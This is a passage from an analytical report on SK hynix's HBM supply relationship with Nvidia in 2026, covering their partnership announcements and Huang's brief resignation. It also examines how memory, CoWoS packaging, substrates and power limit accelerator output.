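The agreements would soften a downturn but not prevent one. To continue the earlier example, suppose the market price halves to 50, and SK hynix sells half of its output at that price and the other half at the contract minimum of 80. The average price is then 65, so revenue falls by 35% instead of 50%, provided that customers honor their agreements and volumes hold. That would be an improvement on 2023, but the agreements have not yet been tested by falling prices. SK hynix looks well covered for 2027 and partly covered for 2028, while its confidence about 2029 depends mostly on its forecast of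 demand.

### What the Chey-Huang meetings produced

Chey Tae-won chairs SK Group, the conglomerate that controls SK hynix. He has met Jensen Huang many times, and the Korean press keeps count. The meetings show that Nvidia values SK hynix as a supplier, but few led to a documented agreement.

| Date | Place | Documented result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Nvidia's headquarters, California | A photograph posted by Chey |
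| January 2025 | CES trade show, Las Vegas | Chey's comments to reporters |
| October 2025 | Gyeongju, South Korea | Plan for an SK data centre with over 50,000 Nvidia processors |
| February 2026 | Silicon Valley | None |
| March 2026 | Nvidia's GTC conference, San Jose | None |
| 1 June 2026 | GTC Taipei | None |
| 5 June 2026 | Pork restaurant, Seoul | Publicity |
| 7 June 2026 | Fried-chicken restaurant, Seoul | Publicity |
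| 8 June 2026 | SK Group's headquarters, Seoul | Multi-year technology partnership |
| 24 July 2026 | AI Summit, San Francisco (joint announcement) | Letters of intent |

On 4 November 2024 Chey told an SK conference in Seoul that Huang had asked him at their last meeting to supply HBM4 six months earlier than planned. Chey said he had passed the request to Kwak, who promised to try. SK hynix was then aiming to deliver HBM4 in the second half of 2025.

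Only Chey has given this account, though it fits what SK hynix did next. In January 2025 he said in Las Vegas that the company's HBM development was running slightly ahead of Nvidia's demands, and in March it sent out 12-high samples. But volume shipments to Nvidia began only at the end of June 2026. Huang's request may have sped up development, but it did not bring Nvidia large quantities of HBM4 before the second half of 2025, SK hynix's existing target.

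In 2026 Huang publicly asked for more memory. He wrote "Please make more" on a sample of HBM4E. On 5 June, outside the pork restaurant, he shouted "HBM! HBM! More HBM!" when given crisps and doughnuts inspired by the product (권, 2026, *"More HBM!"…하이닉스 과자칩 먹은 젠슨 황, 최태원과 올해 4번째 회동*). He added that Rubin needed a lot of HBM and that Nvidia's Vera processors and new PC chips needed a lot of low-power memory. These remarks are good evidence that Nvidia wanted more memory than it was getting, but Huang mentioned no quantity, price or delivery date.

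Two days later Huang had dinner with Chey, Kwak and the head of SK Telecom. They discussed HBM, data centres and robotics, according to *SK, Nvidia deepen AI alliance at another Kkanbu Chicken meetup* (Lee, 2026). The companies announced their partnership the next morning, so they had almost certainly settled its terms before the dinner.

### The June partnership and the July letters of intent

On 8 June SK hynix (2026) and Nvidia announced a multi-year partnership to develop memory for Rubin, Vera processors, and Nvidia's PC and robotics chips. SK hynix will also use Nvidia's software to design chips and simulate its factories. The companies said the agreement "supports supply" of advanced memory, but they did not disclose its value or any volumes.

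At the press conference, Huang said the deal would last more than two years, with an option to keep extending it, and that Nvidia's purchases from SK hynix, already "billions and billions of dollars each year", would grow substantially. He called SK hynix Nvidia's largest memory partner and said it would remain so. Because Nvidia is the buyer, his statement is stronger evidence of SK hynix's lead than most market estimates, though "memory" is a wider category than HBM and Huang was standing beside the supplier's chairman. The Asia Business Daily's *Jensen Huang* (2026) also reports Chey as saying that the two companies would share their research roadmaps. That may matter more than any promise about volume, because SK hynix can start developing memory sooner if it knows early what Nvidia's next accelerator will require.

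Seven weeks later, on 24 July, Nvidia and SK Group announced plans for a partnership worth more than $500 billion (NVIDIA, 2026). They signed letters of intent, which normally record what the parties plan to do without obliging them to buy. SK Telecom would build AI data centres with a capacity of up to 2 gigawatts using Rubin accelerators, and open the first in 2027. SK hynix would develop memory with Nvidia and supply it over the long term. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia and SK Group enter $500 billion AI partnership*, wrote that the announcement had "little to no details". Neither company said how much of the money would go to each part of the partnership, or over how many years they would spend it.

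The $500 billion figure is not an HBM order. Nvidia apparently spent 17.6 trillion won with SK hynix in the first half of 2026, or about $13 billion at October's exchange rate. At that pace, Nvidia would need nearly 19 years to spend $500 billion on SK hynix's memory.

The total also appears to include both what SK Telecom would pay Nvidia for accelerators and what Nvidia would pay SK hynix for memory. Some of that memory would go into the accelerators SK Telecom buys, so the total may count it twice.

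Neither company has since announced a binding contract based on the letters. On 17 November Nvidia announced expanded supply commitments, described as long-term agreements for "multiple critical inputs". Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) lists the partners as TSMC, Foxconn, two packaging companies and two substrate makers, but no memory maker. Nvidia may well have a confidential contract with SK hynix. The strongest public evidence of one is SK hynix's statement that it has agreed its 2027 HBM volumes and prices.

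### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned as chief executive and director on 12 November, and NVIDIA appointed its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive. His sudden departure raised the question of whether the relationship with SK hynix depended on him, because he had presented so much of it in person. NVIDIA said it expected its product roadmap and customer commitments to continue without interruption.

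Korean reporter 권 wrote on 17 November that nothing pointed to a change in HBM supply contracts or production schedules, and quoted an industry source who said the cooperation had never rested on personal ties to Huang alone. 권, 장 and 박 (2026), in *젠슨 황 없는 엔비디아…한국과 AI 동맹에도 변화 생기나*, expected supply and technical cooperation to continue but thought that newer follow-up work on AI data centres, self-driving cars and robots would depend on the new management. The same uncertainty would have applied to the SK Telecom half of the July plan.

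The question lasted eleven days, until NVIDIA announced on 23 November that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as president, chief executive and director. The company said independent directors would continue investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. SK hynix's US-traded shares rose 20% that day, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's US-traded shares surge 20% after Huang's reinstatement as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

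The jump is weak evidence about SK hynix's contracts. The main US index of chip stocks rose 14% on the same day. *젠슨 황 돌아오자 삼성전자·SK하이닉스 시총 123조원 껑충* (박, 2026) reports that SK hynix gained 6.73% and Samsung 6.70% in Seoul the next day. If investors had thought SK hynix's orders depended on Huang's friendship with Chey, its shares should have gained clearly more than Samsung's.

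## How memory and packaging together limit accelerator output

Nvidia can use the HBM it buys only if TSMC has room on its CoWoS lines to package that memory with a processor. Each accelerator also needs processor dies, two in the case of Rubin. The scarcest of these inputs limits how many accelerators Nvidia can finish.

### The smallest input sets the total

For one type of accelerator, the number finished in a given period is roughly

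N = y × min(P × p, H × h / s, W × k)

Here P is the number of processor sets TSMC makes, and p is the share that work. H is the number of HBM stacks the memory makers produce, h is the share that pass their tests, and s is the number of stacks in each accelerator. W is the number of CoWoS wafers TSMC can process, k is the number of packages that fit on each wafer, and y is the packaging yield, the share of assembled packages that work. All three terms are multiplied by y because a failed package can waste the processor and memory inside it.

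Improving yields helps most at the stage where they are lowest. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reported in May that packaging yields had passed 98%, so even a perfect packaging yield would add only about 2% to output. If HBM yields rose from 60% to 66%, 10% more stacks would pass, and accelerator output would rise by 10% for as long as HBM was the binding constraint.

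The limit on accelerator output can move from memory to packaging. Suppose memory makers have 9.6 million usable DRAM dies, CoWoS lines can complete 120,000 working packages, and processors are plentiful. Each accelerator has eight memory stacks. With 12-high stacks, it needs 96 DRAM dies and holds 288 GB. With 8-high stacks, it needs 64 dies and holds 192 GB, two-thirds as much.

| Stack height | Memory is enough for | CoWoS can complete | Output | Total memory |
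|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12-high | 100,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 | 28.8 million GB |
| All 8-high | 150,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 23.0 million GB |
| 60,000 accelerators of each | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 28.8 million GB |

Extra CoWoS capacity would not raise output with 12-high stacks, because there is no memory for the extra packages. With 8-high stacks, packaging is the limit, and 1.92 million DRAM dies are left over. Building half the accelerators with each stack height uses all the DRAM dies and all the packaging capacity.

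HBM and CoWoS can jointly limit output if the buyer can choose the stack height, because it can move towards shorter stacks until it has used up its packaging capacity as well as its memory. If every accelerator must have 12-high stacks, one input limits output and there is usually some of the other left over.

### Which input was scarce from 2023 to 2026

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures are outside estimates.

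| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 120,000 to 140,000 |
| 2027 (forecast) | at least 200,000 |
| 2028 (plan) | 260,000 |

Epoch AI took the figures up to 2025 from SemiWiki and TrendForce. The 2026 range is TrendForce's, as given in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, and other estimates fall inside it. TechNews reported in July that the broker Mizuho had raised its estimate from 120,000 to 140,000. The 2027 figure is market talk reported by Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives the plan for 2028.

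On these estimates, capacity will have grown about ninefold in three years. The number of packages has grown more slowly because packages have become larger. TSMC told analysts in October that it was producing packages five times the size of a reticle (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). A reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres, so by area alone at most 16 such packages fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. TSMC is also developing packages of 14 reticles, and at most five of those would fit on a wafer.

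Packaging was the clear limit at first. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the industry was short of CoWoS packaging capacity, not AI chips, and that TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs. He expected the shortage to ease in about a year and a half.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. As TSMC expanded, the four companies' share of that output fell to between 80 and 85%. Their share of the world's HBM kept rising, and in the second half of 2025 they used almost all of it. Epoch AI concludes that memory became the bottleneck that year and expects it to remain so through 2027.

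Part of that climb is due to the loss of Chinese buyers. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls closed off the market. Losing those sales would have raised the American companies' share even if they had bought no more memory, but they also bought far more. Their spending on chip components rose by about $30 billion from 2024 to 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

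Epoch AI separately estimated that, in 2025 as a whole, the same four companies used over 90% of CoWoS and HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of advanced processor dies. AI companies therefore can't get much more CoWoS or HBM by outbidding other industries, as they could with processor wafers, most of which went into products such as phones and PCs. However, a high share does not prove that an input limits output.

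Sources disagree about how much packaging limits accelerator output in 2026. TechSoda cites a TrendForce projection that the shortfall in CoWoS capacity would shrink from about 20% early in the year to about 10% at the end, and argues that the binding constraint has moved to HBM. But C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts on 16 July that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He also welcomed a competing packaging technology from Intel, since TSMC earns most of its money from processor wafers and can sell more of them if someone else packages the chips.

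Both accounts can be right. A 10% shortfall still leaves some customers waiting, and a company that has secured enough HBM may still be limited by packaging. Wei also warned that customers' forecasts, though each is given in good faith, add up to more demand than TSMC believes there is. SK hynix's claim that demand is twice its supply should be discounted for the same reason.

Memory will probably stay scarce for longer, because packaging is quicker to expand. CoWoS equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, while a memory maker may first have to put up a building. Doubling CoWoS capacity between the end of 2026 and 2028 would require growth of about 41% a year. SK hynix plans to double its memory capacity over five years, or about 15% a year, according to *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026). It can raise HBM output faster by cutting production of ordinary DRAM.

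Processors could become the next limit. Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Wei, asked in July about 3-nanometre and finer chips, said the gap between demand and supply was very big. By September, 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS capacity were all short, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). TSMC is converting older equipment to 3-nanometre production, but its next plants for that process, in Tainan and Arizona, are not due to start volume production until 2027.

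### TSMC's role in SK hynix's memory

SK hynix's output of HBM4 also depends on TSMC. In April 2024 the two companies signed a memorandum of understanding to develop HBM4 together, starting with the base die, and to improve how SK hynix's memory works with CoWoS. Such a memorandum records intentions and normally doesn't reserve capacity.

Chey Tae-won met Wei in Taiwan on 3 June 2026, their first meeting in person since June 2024. SK hynix said they agreed to expand their cooperation on next-generation HBM and advanced packaging (ANI, *SK Group Chief Strengthens AI Partnerships Ahead of Nvidia CEO's Seoul Visit*, 2026). The published account gives no volumes, so the meeting is not evidence that Nvidia will get more memory or packaging.

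The cooperation means the terms in the formula are not independent. SK hynix can finish only as many HBM4 stacks as it has base dies from TSMC, however much DRAM it makes. But base dies probably did not limit output in 2026, because they don't compete with Rubin's processors for 3-nanometre wafers. Wei said in July that the only chips made on older processes in short supply were those tied to AI, such as power-management chips and sensors.

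### Shorter stacks for Rubin

Nvidia designed Rubin with eight 12-high stacks of HBM4, but in August it reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix to supply a larger share of Rubin's HBM4 as 8-high stacks. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*, wrote that Nvidia wanted more flexibility in balancing heat, packaging yields and memory supply. A Rubin with eight 8-high stacks would have 192 GB of memory instead of 288 GB.

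The proposed changes to Rubin Ultra, a more powerful version due in the second half of 2027, are much larger. Nvidia had announced up to 1 terabyte (TB) of HBM4E for each accelerator. The technology news site The Information reported, according to 권, that Nvidia has since tested at least three versions with different amounts of memory, including some with 192 and 256 GB. Those would have 11 to 33% less memory than the ordinary Rubin. Some test versions have fewer than the 16 stacks Nvidia announced, or use HBM4 instead of HBM4E, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*.

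Both capacities match a design with eight 8-high stacks, which would contain 64 DRAM dies. Such an accelerator would hold 192 GB with the 3 GB dies of HBM4, or 256 GB with the 4 GB dies that HBM4E can use. The earlier plan of sixteen 12-high stacks would require 192 dies, so the same supply of dies could go into three times as many accelerators with the eight-stack design. The comparison may exaggerate the cut, because the 1 TB version that Nvidia showed publicly had four processor dies. A smaller version with two would lose less memory per processor.

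SK hynix said on its October earnings call that customers have a limited amount of HBM and want to build as many accelerators as possible, so they use shorter stacks to get more stacks out of the same total capacity. According to 董, the company added that denser dies make up for much of the capacity lost when a customer moves from 12-high HBM4 to 8-high HBM4E. With 4 GB dies, a stack's capacity would fall only from 36 to 32 GB.

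The company had a reason to present the change this way, since investors feared that shorter stacks meant weaker demand for memory, but the arithmetic supports its account. Shorter stacks also shift work to other parts of the supply chain. In the example above, making 150,000 accelerators instead of 100,000 would take 50% more base dies, processors and CoWoS packages, nearly all of them from TSMC.

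Using shorter stacks to build more accelerators increases total computing power and memory bandwidth but not total memory, so the benefit grows by less than the number of accelerators. An 8-high Rubin can read memory as fast as a 12-high one, because its stacks have as many data pins, but it holds less. DeepSeek R1's weights fit on three 12-high Rubins with 194 GB to spare, but they need four 8-high Rubins, which leave only 98 GB. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, therefore expects that buyers may have to reconsider how many accelerators they need.

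Heat, yield and cost offer other explanations for the change:

- **Heat.** In a taller stack, heat from the lower dies has to pass through more layers to reach the cooling plate. Industry sources told Han (2026), in *HBM4 battle shifts to cooling as hybrid bonding slips*, that heat would decide the competition in high-capacity HBM.
- **Yield.** Makers lose fewer short stacks to faulty bonding. If they bonded each die correctly 97% of the time, the same DRAM would supply about 69% more accelerators at 8-high, not 50%. 권 also cites doubts about whether 12-high HBM4E would pass validation and reach a good yield.
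- **Cost.** Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, attributes the change to rising memory prices, which make bandwidth a better buy than capacity.

These explanations overlap, since memory is expensive largely because it is scarce. Scarcity probably matters most, because Nvidia already knew that tall stacks were hard to cool when it chose them, whereas the shortage worsened during 2026. Nvidia has tested HBM4 as a substitute for HBM4E, which makes sense if it doubts it can get enough HBM4E. 董 mentions media reports that Nvidia also lowered its bandwidth target for HBM4, which would let more of suppliers' stacks qualify.

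If memory scarcity is the reason for the shorter stacks, Nvidia presumably expects to have some spare packaging capacity. Shorter stacks would not let it build more accelerators if CoWoS were already the tighter limit.

### Rubin's reported delay

*엔비디아 루빈 공급망 '이중 병목'설…삼성·SK HBM4에 두산 기판 소재까지* (이, 2026) reported on 17 November that large shipments of Vera Rubin would slip to the first half of 2027. It describes a possible "double bottleneck" in HBM supply and substrate yield, rather than in HBM and CoWoS. Its headline also names substrate material from Doosan, a Korean supplier.

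Nvidia's account was more positive. In July, Huang said the company was on track to deliver "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). 권 reports that Nvidia said with its November results that it was expanding production of its 72-accelerator Rubin racks and had begun supplying customers.

Nvidia's statement does not rule out a delay, because a company can begin supplying customers months before it ships in bulk. Its forecast that revenue will rise from $115.8 billion to about $130 billion in the following quarter does not rule one out either, since Blackwell could account for the growth. The reported rate of more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month is harder to reconcile with a serious delay, but it amounts to only about 72,000 accelerators a month. Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion a quarter implies that it sells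 several times that many accelerators in total, unless each one, including its share of the rack, brings in hundreds of thousands of dollars on average.

A general shortage of CoWoS capacity is unlikely to cause any delay at that rate. Even if only eight Rubin packages fitted on a wafer, 72,000 packages a month would need 9,000 wafers, or about 7% of the monthly capacity forecast for the end of 2026. Packaging could still delay Rubin if Nvidia gave most of its share to Blackwell, or if the larger packages proved difficult to make. HBM supply is a more plausible cause, given SK hynix's late start with HBM4, though SK hynix said in October that it was shipping on the schedule agreed with its main customer.

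If the substrate report is right, substrates can limit accelerator output as HBM and CoWoS do, because TSMC cannot finish a package without a good one. The formula should therefore include a term for substrates and for anything else an accelerator cannot ship without. Wei said in July that testing machines were in short supply. In October, an analyst on TSMC's call listed substrates and the lasers used in networking among the possible constraints, along with HBM and packaging.

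Racks can also be a bottleneck. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) describes reports that a large circuit board inside the new Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra was hard to manufacture and could delay the system to 2028. Nvidia denied any change to its plans. HBM and CoWoS have been the most persistent limits since 2023, but a shortage of a much cheaper part can stop a finished accelerator from reaching a customer.

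### Power and networking

The research firm Counterpoint expects limits on memory bandwidth, advanced packaging, networking and power to continue, according to 권. Unlike the others, power limits how many accelerators customers can run rather than how many Nvidia can build. If data centres fall behind, finished accelerators could sit in storage.

A Stanford course page calls energy the current bottleneck because it is growing by 15% a year while chip production is growing by 45%. The growth rates alone don't show that energy is the bottleneck now, because it limits output only once chip production has outgrown it, and that also depends on the current supply of each. TSMC has sent teams to check construction and power at American data centres, partly to make sure its chips don't end up in storage. It said in October that the results were good and that the cloud companies were well prepared.
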